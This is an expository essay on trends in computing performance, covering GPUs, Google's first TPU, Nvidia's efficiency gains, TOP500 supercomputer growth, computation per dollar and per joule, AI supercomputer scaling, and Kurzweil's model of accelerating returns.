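Nvidia and its competitors were selling graphics chips, the most successful accelerators, to gamers in the 1990s, before CPUs reached their power limit. To draw a frame of a video game, a computer calculates the colors of hundreds of thousands of pixels or more, using much the same steps for each. The pixels hardly depend on each other, so the serial share of the work is tiny and a chip with many simple arithmetic units suits it.

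Scientists noticed that their simulations had a similar structure, but early graphics chips accepted only drawing commands. A researcher who wanted to add up columns of numbers had to encode them as images. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general calculations for its chips in an extended version of the C language. They still had to rewrite the parallel parts of each program, and the serial parts stayed on the CPU, so Amdahl's law still limited the overall speedup.

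Neural networks suited these chips unusually well. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. Computing a whole layer of neurons for many inputs is a matrix multiplication, which contains a huge number of independent multiplications.

In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia graphics chips to train AlexNet, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. Dally notes that its basic training algorithms dated from the 1980s and that large collections of labeled images existed by about 2009, and he concludes that computing power was what had been missing. This account benefits Nvidia, and AlexNet also used newer training techniques, but training would have taken impractically long without fast parallel chips. The lowest error rate in the main image-recognition competition fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5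 percent a few years later.

Nvidia had not designed these chips for neural networks. Its Kepler chips of 2012 did most of their arithmetic in 32-bit floating point, which graphics required. Gamers had therefore paid for much of the hardware's development before researchers found its most important new use. Nvidia added faster 16-bit arithmetic in the following years and the matrix instruction in 2017, after neural networks had become a large market.

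### Google's first TPU

Google designed its TPU chip specifically for neural networks. Its engineers had discussed specialized chips since 2006, but the few applications that could use them ran almost for free on spare data center capacity. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need to double its data centers. A team then designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, and it was in use by 2015. The chip only did inference, which means running a network after training, and Google bought ordinary graphics chips for training.

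*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and compares it with others. The chip's main part is a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each holding one of the neural network's weights as an 8-bit number. In every clock cycle, a cell multiplies its weight by an input from the left, adds the product to a running total from above, and passes the total down and the input to the right. The chip can therefore read an input from memory once and use it 256 times. Each cell does two operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition, so at 700 MHz the 65,536 cells can do about 92 trillion operations a second.

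The researchers tested six networks that represented 95 percent of Google's demand for neural-network inference. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 graphics processor (GPU), both then in Google's data centers. The table gives the speed per chip relative to the CPU.

| Network | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network 1 | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected network 2 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
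| Network for sequences such as text 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Network for sequences such as text 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Image-style network 1 | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Image-style network 2 | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average weighted by Google's use | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU on the weighted average but only 14.5 times as fast on the unweighted geometric mean. Compared with the GPU, it was about 15 times as fast on the weighted average and 13 times on the geometric mean.

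The TPU also did 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 29 times as much as the GPU. These figures leave out the power used by the host server, an ordinary computer that sends the TPU instructions and data. With the host included, the TPU did 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 16 times as much as the GPU.

Part of the TPU's advantage over the CPU came from using 8-bit integers, which are shorter than the floating-point numbers the CPU used. The CPU ran floating-point code because fast 8-bit code was hard to write for it. The researchers converted only one network to 8-bit integers for the CPU, which then ran it about 3.5 times as fast. If the other networks had gained as much, the TPU's 83-fold advantage would have shrunk to 24-fold, or about tenfold with the host's power included. That is still a large difference for a chip made with 28-nanometer technology, a generation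 behind the CPU's 22 nanometers.

The comparison with the GPU depends heavily on response time. The developers of one application required answers within 7 milliseconds, which left too little time to collect a large batch of requests. Under that limit, the GPU reached only 37 percent of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80 percent. The researchers had also switched off the K80's faster clock mode, but on one network it improved work per watt by only about 10 percent. A newer GPU, the P40, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it was not available when Google deployed the TPU. All but one of the researchers had worked on the TPU, and they tested it on Google's own applications.

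The TPU also left much of its capacity unused, running at 23 percent of its peak speed on average. On four of the networks, it spent a large part of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. At a tenth of its full workload, it still used 88 percent of its full power, compared with 56 percent for the CPU. The TPU's efficiency advantage is therefore smaller when the chip often sits idle.

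Jouppi and colleagues mention a specialized chip from 1995 that ran neural networks 25 times as fast as a workstation of the time. When single-thread performance grew by 52 percent a year, ordinary processors could close that gap in under eight years. At 9 percent a year, they would need about 37 years. Slower CPU progress thus made it more worthwhile to design a specialized chip, even if the chip was no better than before.

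### How Nvidia's chips became a thousand times faster

According to Dally's 2023 talk, Nvidia's peak speed for inference on one chip rose from about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100 about a decade later, doubling every year. The magazine IEEE Spectrum named this trend after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Merritt's article *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog.

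By 2026 Dally had extended the trend to the Blackwell generation, with 20,000 trillion operations a second. He divides the gains as follows.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | – | 2 |
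| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Sparsity means that many of a network's weights are zero. Nvidia's chips, starting with the Ampere generation of 2020, can skip half of the weights if two in every group of four are zero. Developers have to prepare a network to use this feature, and many networks run without it.

Dally found that manufacturing contributed only a factor of 2.5 in performance per watt over ten years, or about 10 percent a year. The names of the manufacturing generations went from 28 to 5 nanometers over this period, but they no longer correspond to any actual dimension. Dally says the distance between wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, even from the 28-nanometer generation to the later 4-nanometer one.

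How much of the gain to credit to shorter numbers depends partly on what is measured. The Next Platform, a trade publication, credited them with a factor of only four and the rest of the architecture with a factor of 100. A number with a quarter of the bits takes up a quarter of the memory, but a circuit for multiplying it needs only about a sixteenth of the energy. Either four or sixteen is therefore defensible, and the total gain is the same in both versions.

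The list also barely covers power. National Academies slides with the same chart put the 12-year gain at 1,250-fold in efficiency and 5,000-fold in speed, so the newest chips draw about four times as much power. The second piece of silicon is the only factor in the list that could explain part of this increase, so the other factors must include some of the effect of running hotter chips.

These are also peak speeds, and the chart compares 32-bit arithmetic at the start with 4-bit arithmetic at the end. A weather simulation that needs high-precision numbers and multiplies few matrices gets little benefit from the shorter number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity, which together account for a factor of 400 in the first 1,000-fold speedup.

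### Which gains Nvidia cannot repeat

Number formats have been halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings would leave a single bit. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. To make this workable, Nvidia gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 values cover the range the group needs. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, stayed within about 1 percent of its 8-bit accuracy on several tests. Peak inference throughput on a Blackwell chip was three times as high as with 8 bits. A 2-bit number would have only four values, and it is doubtful that networks could work as well with so few.

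Larger instructions have already produced a 12.5-fold gain, but they can save little more energy. Dally estimates that instruction overhead accounts for about 11 percent of the energy current chips use, so eliminating it completely would make them only about 12 percent more efficient.

Sparsity could give another factor of two if networks still worked with three of every four weights set to zero. Nvidia gained a factor of two by adding a second piece of silicon, about which Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit". It can join more pieces, but each one costs money and uses power.

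He is still optimistic. One of his proposals is to store logarithms instead of ordinary numbers. Multiplication then becomes addition, and the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number falls from 13 to 9 percent, although adding two such numbers is harder. His group also built a test chip that did about 96 trillion operations a second per watt, roughly ten times as many as the H100. The chip reached that figure with 4-bit numbers at its lowest voltage, where it presumably ran at about 150 MHz instead of its maximum of 1,760 MHz. A commercial chip that slow would need many more arithmetic units, and so more silicon, to match the total speed of a chip with a faster clock.

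### Does specialization run out?

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialization can only postpone the effects of slower transistor scaling. A specialized chip is faster because its designers arrange a limited number of transistors to suit one problem. As they get closer to the best arrangement, further gains have to come from more or better transistors.

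Nvidia was more confident at the time. In *The Future of Computing*, Dally (2019) declared Moore's law dead but said that accelerators could keep improving in both speed and efficiency. His forecast has held up so far. Peak speed on his chart rose almost 77-fold between Nvidia's chip of about 2018 and Blackwell. But much of that increase came from shorter number formats, sparsity and Blackwell's second piece of silicon, which are the hardest gains to repeat.

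Hennessy, who had promoted specialized chips as the best way forward, said in January 2026 that their first decade was nearly over and the easy gains were "largely harvested". He thinks further progress will need new algorithms, models and chip designs as well as better manufacturing. Memory bandwidth is one difficulty. By his figures, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold between the second and seventh versions of Google's TPU, but memory bandwidth rose only about 12-fold. A network that spends most of its time waiting for data speeds up by closer to 12 times than 50.

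*Defying Moore*, a study in the magazine Communications of the ACM, is more favorable to specialization. The researchers first estimated how much a chip for neural networks would gain from better manufacturing alone. They divided the run time into work limited by memory bandwidth, by arithmetic and by delays, and extended Amdahl's law to all three:

speed-up = 1 / (b/B + c/C + d/D)

The small letters are the shares of run time and the capitals are the speed-ups of each kind of work. For a language model, they put arithmetic at 64 percent and delays at 10 percent, which leaves 26 percent for memory bandwidth. Going from 12- to 3-nanometer technology makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. If delays improve by the square root of 6.7, or 2.6, and memory bandwidth stays the same, the speed-up is

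1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of manufacturing would traditionally have given an eightfold improvement. The researchers checked the formula by predicting how much faster Nvidia's A100 would be than its predecessor. For one language model, it predicted a 2.3-fold speedup, and they measured 2.1-fold. For a recommendation system, it predicted 1.8-fold, but the actual speedup was only 1.2-fold. The formula tends to overestimate, so the benefit of newer manufacturing may be even smaller than it predicts.

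They then modeled a chip called Galileo, which leaves out GPU features that neural networks don't need, such as 64-bit arithmetic and very large register files. In their simulations, a 12-nanometer Galileo outperformed both the 7-nanometer A100 and the 5-nanometer H100. If the simulations are accurate, better design can make up for being two or more manufacturing generations behind.

Nobody has built Galileo, though, and simulations usually leave out problems that arise in real chips and software. The result also does not refute Fuchs and Wentzlaff, because designers can remove 64-bit arithmetic only once, and the next version of Galileo would need another source of gains. The study is good evidence that Nvidia's chips still had room for specialization, but it gives little reason to expect such gains every few years.

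The argument for a wall is strongest when the problem stays the same, but neural networks have kept changing. Developers adapted them to use numbers with fewer bits and sparse weights, which gave chip designers new ways to save energy. Changes in the networks can also make a specialized chip less useful. Jouppi and colleagues found that all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading 2016 conference dealt with the type of network typically used for images, which made up only about 5 percent of Google's workload.

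### Transistors, memory and packaging in 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but each generation brings smaller benefits. *Defying Moore* gives these estimates relative to 12-nanometer technology.

| Technology | Area per transistor | Power | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

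From the 5-nanometer to the 3-nanometer process, the area per transistor fell by more than a third, but the cost per transistor fell by only 4 percent and the power per transistor did not fall. The smaller area meant a 3-nanometer chip could hold 57 percent more transistors in the same space, but by the end of 2025 the densest chips on sale were only about 35 percent denser than Apple's 5-nanometer M1 of 2020.

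On-chip memory is a large part of the reason. Its cells have almost stopped shrinking, and the newest processes, 18A from Intel and 2-nanometer from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, improve its density by less than 20 percent. This is a particular problem for accelerators, which save energy by keeping data on the chip. Main memory density is also improving slowly, doubling about once a decade.

Chipmakers have found other ways to save space. For example, they can move the power wires to the back of the chip, which frees room on the front without shrinking the transistors. Meanwhile, the date in the industry's roadmap for reaching a feature spacing of 8 nanometers (measured as half the distance from one feature to the next) has slipped from 2028 to 2033.

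More of the progress now comes from packaging, which means connecting several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost like one chip. The machines that print chips can expose only about 800 square millimeters at once, and Nvidia's largest chips had already reached that limit. Each Blackwell GPU therefore consists of two pieces of that size, surrounded by eight stacks of memory chips. Stacked memory has about 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the energy per access, but it takes at least as long to respond.

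Blackwell came out in 2024 with 208 billion transistors, almost four times as many as the A100 had in 2020, which is very close to a doubling every two years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon, each with only about twice as many transistors as the A100. Whether Moore's law still holds for these chips therefore depends on whether Blackwell counts as one chip or two.

Developers of large AI models connect thousands of GPUs. Dally estimates that the computation needed to train a leading model grew 10-million-fold between 2012 and about 2024. Faster chips supplied a factor of about 5,000, and the remaining factor of 2,000 came mainly from using more chips at once. Buyers pay for each additional chip, so adding chips raises total performance but not performance per dollar.

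## 1985–2026: whether total computing performance stayed smooth

Large computers can stay on their old performance trend for years after the chips inside them have fallen behind it, as long as someone pays for more chips. The speed of the largest computers therefore has to be measured separately from computation per dollar and per joule.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Owners run Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, and report how many floating-point operations their machines complete per second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

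*Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* (Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues) reported that performance seemed to have grown steadily over 50 years, even though vendors and architectures had changed rapidly. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) later identified two breaks in that growth. Until 2008, the speed of the fastest machine on the list, the speed of the slowest and the average across all 500 each grew by 91 percent a year. Growth then slowed to 55 percent a year for the slowest machine, and from 2013 it slowed for the average too.

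Later lists confirm that growth slowed after 2013. The leading machine's performance grew by 90 percent a year between the November lists of 1993 and 2005, and by 82 percent a year from 2005 to 2013, so the end of Dennard scaling hardly shows. From 2013 to November 2026 it grew by only 38 percent a year, from 33.9 to 2,198 petaflops. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) puts the sum of all 500 machines at 250 petaflops in November 2013, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts it at 19.57 exaflops in November 2026, an increase of 40 percent a year. If the sum had kept growing at its earlier rate of 91 percent a year, it would have passed 1,100 exaflops, about 58 times the actual figure. The list is now more than six years behind that trend.

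Growth in the speed of the last-ranked machine has slowed further since the compilers published their figures. Between the November lists of 2013 and 2026, the speed needed to get onto the list rose from 0.118 to 2.857 petaflops, or 28 percent a year.

To find the cause of the 2008 break, Strohmaier and colleagues looked at new machines without accelerators and counted their processor sockets, each of which holds one processor. Before 2008, the number of sockets per machine grew by 29 percent a year and the speed per socket by 45 percent. Together these compound to 87 percent a year, close to the observed 91 percent. After 2008, the speed per socket kept growing by 45 percent a year, because Linpack is parallel enough for extra cores to make up for the stagnant speed of each core. But the number of sockets grew by only 7 percent a year, which brought the combined growth down to the observed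 55 percent. On this evidence, the break happened because buyers were increasing the size of their machines more slowly.

Strohmaier gave what sounds like a different explanation in 2019. The Next Platform reported that he blamed the end of Dennard scaling and called the 2008 change "a real clean break". The two accounts are consistent if each new processor cost more or used more power than the last, so that the same budget covered fewer of them. Neither account includes prices that would show this. Some people had blamed the recession that began in 2007, but the slowdown outlasted it. An article on TOP500's website said there was no definitive cause.

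The 2019 account explains why the list's total performance slowed five years later than the performance of its lowest-ranked machine. Companies own most of the smaller machines, and they bought less when new ones offered little improvement for the price. The largest machines, which dominate the total, mostly belong to government laboratories with stable budgets. A laboratory could save for an extra year or two and then buy a proportionally larger machine. The average age of a listed machine doubled to more than 15 months between 2008 and 2013, and after that the laboratories could not keep lengthening the time between purchases. The Next Platform adds that GPUs probably made up part of the shortfall, and that a switch of this kind can help only once.

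Linpack is an easy test in some ways because it hardly depends on memory speed. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore compared the leading machines with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for real scientific programs. The winners' speeds grew by 85 percent a year and the leading machines' by 89 percent. These similar growth rates suggest that Linpack did not badly distort the trend. They are stronger evidence than the 0.99 correlation Strohmaier and colleagues also report between the two series, since any two series that grow exponentially for 20 years will correlate strongly.

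The list contains no large jumps. The biggest single-year increase came in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator reached 35.9 teraflops, five times the speed of the previous leader. At a growth rate of 89 percent a year, that increase would have taken 2.5 years, so it was 1.5 years ahead of the trend. Measured against the slower growth of the preceding eight years, it was 2.2 years ahead. Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" jump.

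By 2026 the list had become a poor guide to total computing. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new machines in November, the fewest ever, down from a former norm of about 190 per list. The list's combined performance grew by 4.4 percent in six months. Over the same period companies were building AI data centers as fast as they could get the hardware, but most of these never appear on the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Some large scientific machines are also missing because, as The Next Platform noted, national laboratories in China and a center at the University of Illinois do not submit results. The slowdown after 2013 began well before the AI boom, but the near-standstill of late 2026 is mostly due to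 more chips going into AI data centers that the list leaves out.

### What a dollar buys

The economist William Nordhaus built the longest record of computing progress. *The Progress of Computing* (2001) estimated that efficiency improved only about tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or roughly 2 percent a year. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by 55 percent a year. A later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, put the total improvement since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard. Nordhaus reports one major break, an acceleration around the war. Computers later moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors, but a 61-year average cannot show whether growth stayed even through each change.

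Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched SPEC scores for CPUs to prices from three websites, adjusted the prices for inflation, and estimated separate growth rates for three periods. For GPUs they used Epoch AI's data on 32-bit speed per dollar, which begin in 2006. They report cost declines as base-10 logarithms, which are converted in the table to yearly growth in computation per dollar.

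| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, throughput on integer programs | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| CPUs, speed on one integer program | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| GPUs | – | 39% | 20% |

The average for the last period is low partly because one of the four benchmarks, single-program floating-point speed, became about 15 percent more expensive each year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI and similar work raised demand for such machines, and that shortages during the pandemic raised prices further. The slowdown began before the pandemic, though.

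The researchers conclude that the fall in the cost of computing slowed only after about 2015. CPU throughput did keep growing at about the old rate until 2015, but that measure ignores price, and their cost results do not support the conclusion. Computation per dollar on CPUs grew less than half as fast after 2005 as before, and the change was statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks. The estimates also cannot show exactly when growth changed, because the researchers chose 2005 and 2015 as breakpoints in advance.

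GPU performance grew faster than CPU performance in both later periods, but it never matched the CPU growth rate of 57 percent a year before 2005. GPU growth also slowed after 2015. These GPU figures leave out the gains from shorter number formats, so they understate progress for neural networks.

### Why official prices exaggerated the slowdown

According to the official US price index for processors, prices fell by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, after decades of steep declines. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimated that prices adjusted for performance actually fell by 42 percent a year. A dollar buys about 6 percent more performance after a 6 percent price fall, and 72 percent more after a 42 percent fall (1/0.58 ≈ 1.72).

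The official index tracks each chip's price for as long as the chip is on sale. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later introduces one that is twice as fast, also for $300. Around 2000, Intel would also have cut the old chip's price, say to $150, and the index would have recorded a 50 percent fall. If Intel leaves the old chip at $300, the index records no change, although buyers now get twice the performance for the same price.

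Intel's list prices changed in this way. Within a year of launch, Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001. It did the same for about 60 percent of the chips from 2004–2009 and about 20 percent of later ones. Intel may have wanted more revenue from older chips, or it may have given large customers discounts that didn't appear on the list. Outsiders cannot tell, because Intel does not publish the prices it actually charges.

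Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates from many chips how price depends on quality, then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality over time. They measured quality by benchmark scores. When they measured it by technical features such as clock speed, the index's decline slowed sharply after 2004, much as the official index's did, because clock speeds had stopped rising while performance kept improving.

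The figure of 42 percent may still be too high. Byrne and colleagues also report that benchmark throughput grew by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, and that the average price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price of a given level of performance fell by about 31 percent a year (0.89/1.29 ≈ 0.69). Coyle and Hampton's figures, which use retail prices and mostly server benchmarks, imply an average decline of about 19 percent a year for 2005–2015.

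All of these estimates show a much faster fall than the official index, but they still show a slowdown in the processors themselves. Byrne and colleagues found that performance grew by 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent from 2000 to 2004, and 29 percent after that, even with the gains from multiple cores. After 2015, Coyle and Hampton's average for CPUs no longer differs significantly from the official index, so the index's slow decline was roughly right by then.

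### What a joule buys

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found in 2011 that computations per joule had doubled every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age, or 54 percent growth a year. He later looked at the years after 2000 separately and reported in a blog post, *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, that the doubling time for those years in the same data was 2.6 years, or 31 percent a year. A single trend line through some 60 years had hidden the slowdown. Over 16 years, doubling every 1.6 years gives a gain of about 1,000-fold, while doubling every 2.6 years gives about 70-fold.

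Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend. Koomey attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to "2000 or so", earlier than most accounts do. The turning point could have come a few years later, since comparing doubling times before and after 2000 doesn't show exactly when the trend changed.

These figures are for computers working at full speed, which most computers rarely do. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD argued that energy use while idle or asleep matters more for a typical PC, and that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016. Lower idle use saves energy for laptop users, but little more can be saved once idle use is close to zero, and it doesn't help a data center that runs its chips hard all day.

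The energy efficiency of supercomputers has improved at a similar rate to Koomey's later trend. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient machine on the list performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 and 65.39 billion in 2023. This 14.5-fold gain in about ten years again means a doubling time of about 2.6 years. Many of the efficient machines used GPUs, so in this record these accelerators helped keep efficiency on the slower trend but did not restore the earlier, faster one.

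### More chips and more money

AI supercomputers have the largest gap between total speed and efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of them and estimates trends from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running, between 2019 and early 2025. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the TOP500 sum grew even in its best years.

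| Leading AI supercomputers | Multiple per year |
|---|---|
| Total speed | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 |
| Power | 2.0 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 |

More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the growth in performance. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit with about seven times as many chips, so each chip must have been about seven times as fast.

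Higher spending accounts for more of the growth than this division suggests. If speed grows 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, speed per dollar grows only 1.32-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending supplied about 70 percent of the growth in speed (ln 1.9 / ln 2.5), and more speed per dollar supplied about 30 percent. The cost per installed chip also rose by about 19 percent a year, so part of the improvement per chip came from buying more expensive chips.

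Speed per dollar and speed per watt both grew by about a third each year, well below the 54 to 57 percent of earlier decades. Yet the total speed of these machines grew faster than any series on the TOP500. Someone who looked only at total speed would conclude that progress had accelerated, even though efficiency growth had slowed and had not recovered.

The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputer capacity and use the chips' theoretical peak speed rather than measured speed. The trend also starts in 2019, and Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above it, so starting earlier would probably have shown slower growth.

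Growth has continued since then. ITPro reports that by November 2026 the two largest AI data centers together had the computing power of about 2.12 million Nvidia H100 chips. The larger one must therefore have had the equivalent of at least 1.06 million, compared with about 200,000 for Colossus 20 months earlier, which is growth of at least 2.7-fold a year.

Total computing performance cannot keep growing at this rate for long without enormous spending. Pilz and colleagues calculate that on current trends the leading machine of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect power to become the main constraint. If so, growth in total performance could slow sharply even if chips kept improving at the same rate.

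### Breaks at different dates

Measured in the same way, as growth per year, none of the longer series kept its pace.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth | Date of break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per joule at full speed | 54% | 31% | about 2000 |
| Computation per dollar, CPUs | 57% | 23%, then 3% | 2005 and 2015 (chosen in advance) |
| TOP500, last machine | 91% | 55%, then 28% | 2008 |
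| TOP500, leading machine | 82–90% | 38% | about 2013 |
| TOP500, sum | 91% | 40% | 2013 |

The slowdowns came in roughly the order one would expect if a single cause spread from chips to supercomputers. Energy per operation was the first to stop improving at its old rate. Speed gains for single programs slowed around 2004, when chipmakers could no longer compensate by running chips hotter. Companies that bought small supercomputers reacted within a few years, and government laboratories reacted around 2013. This order is only suggestive, because the breaks in energy and cost depend partly on where researchers divided their data. Still, it means that a total dominated by well-funded buyers can look smooth for most of a decade after its components have slowed.

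### Was the first TPU a jump?

Google's first TPU ran the company's neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU of the time, on an average weighted by use. At 50 percent a year, the rate for CPUs before 2004, this equals

ln(29) / ln(1.5) ≈ 8.3 years

of progress. At the 23 percent a year of 2003–2011 it equals 16.3 years. The TPU therefore passes AI Impacts' ten-year mark only with the slower trend as the baseline. Strictly, one should also subtract the time between the two chips, which was about a year.

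However, Google could have used GPUs for this work, and the TPU was about 15 times as fast as Google's K80 GPUs. Pilz and colleagues cite general growth in speed per AI chip of 28 percent a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 38 percent in 16-bit, which can serve as the earlier trend.

| Comparison | Gain | Earlier growth per year | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 29-fold | 50% | 8.3 |
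| CPU | 29-fold | 23% | 16.3 |
| CPU running 8-bit code (estimate) | 8.3-fold | 23% | 10.2 |
| K80 GPU | 15-fold | 38% | 8.4 |
| K80 GPU | 15-fold | 28% | 11.0 |

The third row assumes that 8-bit code on the CPU would have helped all of Google's networks as much as it helped the one network that the engineers converted. Results are similar for work per watt. With the host server included, the TPU did 16 times as much work per watt as the K80, equal to about 10.4 years of progress at Koomey's later rate.

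So the TPU was a jump of roughly a decade's progress for one kind of work, which is borderline substantial by AI Impacts' standard. The lead shrank quickly. Nvidia's P40, released in 2016, had about half the TPU's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a gap of only about two years of progress at 38 percent a year.

Such a jump can almost disappear in a total. Suppose neural networks make up 1 percent of a data center's output, and a new chip does 29 times as much of that work. If the total is the sum of all output, it rises from 100 to 128. At 50 percent a year, that is about seven months of progress. If the data center instead has to do the same mix of work as before, Amdahl's law applies, and the whole workload runs only

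1 / (0.99 + 0.01/29) ≈ 1.01

times as fast, which is about nine days of progress. The company also installs the new chips over months or years, which spreads out even this small gain.

### How the weights decide the answer

The same thing happens to growth rates. Suppose serial and parallel work both grow by 50 percent a year, until serial growth slows to 20 percent and parallel growth rises to 60 percent. The table shows two totals that start at 100, one with 90 percent of its initial weight on serial work and the other with 30 percent.

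| Year | Serial work | Parallel work | Total, 90% serial | Total, 30% serial | Old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 249 | 1,049 | 329 | 809 | 759 |
| 10 | 619 | 10,995 | 1,657 | 7,882 | 5,767 |

For example, the total with 90 percent serial work in year 10 is 0.9 × 619 + 0.1 × 10,995 ≈ 1,657. It has grown by an average of 32 percent a year and is three years behind the old trend. The total with 30 percent serial work has grown by an average of 55 percent a year and is nine months ahead. This second total grows by 48 percent in the first year after the change, so an observer would hardly notice the change.

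The first total's growth also recovers over time, from 24 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the tenth, because parallel work has by then become two-thirds of the total. Serial work has not sped up at all. The fastest-growing part of a sum like this always becomes a larger share of it, so the total tends to show a temporary slowdown even when one kind of work has slowed permanently.

Coyle and Hampton ran into this problem when they combined CPUs and GPUs, because they had no data on how much people used each. They tried three sets of weights. In the first two, the GPU weight started at 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 10 or 30 percent a year. In the third, it followed GPUs' share of performance in the TOP500.

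| Weights | Growth in computation per dollar, 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 23% | 3% |
| GPU share grows slowly | 23% | 4% |
| GPU share as in the TOP500 | 26% | 15% |
| GPU share grows quickly | 23% | 21% |

Computing costs nearly stopped falling after 2015 if the GPU share grew slowly, but kept falling almost as fast as before if it grew quickly. In the fast-growth case, the combined index improved slightly faster than GPUs alone (21 versus 20 percent a year). This is possible because GPUs had already become much cheaper relative to CPUs since 2006, so shifting weight from CPUs to GPUs lowers the average cost even in a year when neither chip improves.

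## 2001–2024: how the processor case entered arguments about AI progress

In January 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the end of any one technology would hardly slow progress in computing. Intel was still planning for 10 GHz processors at the time, and the switch to multicore chips had not yet happened.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He wrote that each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then leveling off. In his account, another paradigm takes over when one approaches its limit, so the S-curves together form one continuing exponential.

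He also claimed that the growth rate was rising. In his data, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the data implies growth of 78 percent a year in 2000 and 108 percent in 2020.

Kurzweil explained the acceleration by feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design better ones. In simplified form, his model is:

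computing power per dollar = a × knowledge

yearly gain in knowledge = b × spending on computing × computing power per dollar

Substituting the first line into the second gives a yearly growth rate of a × b × spending. With constant spending, computing power grows exponentially. If spending rises, the growth rate rises too.

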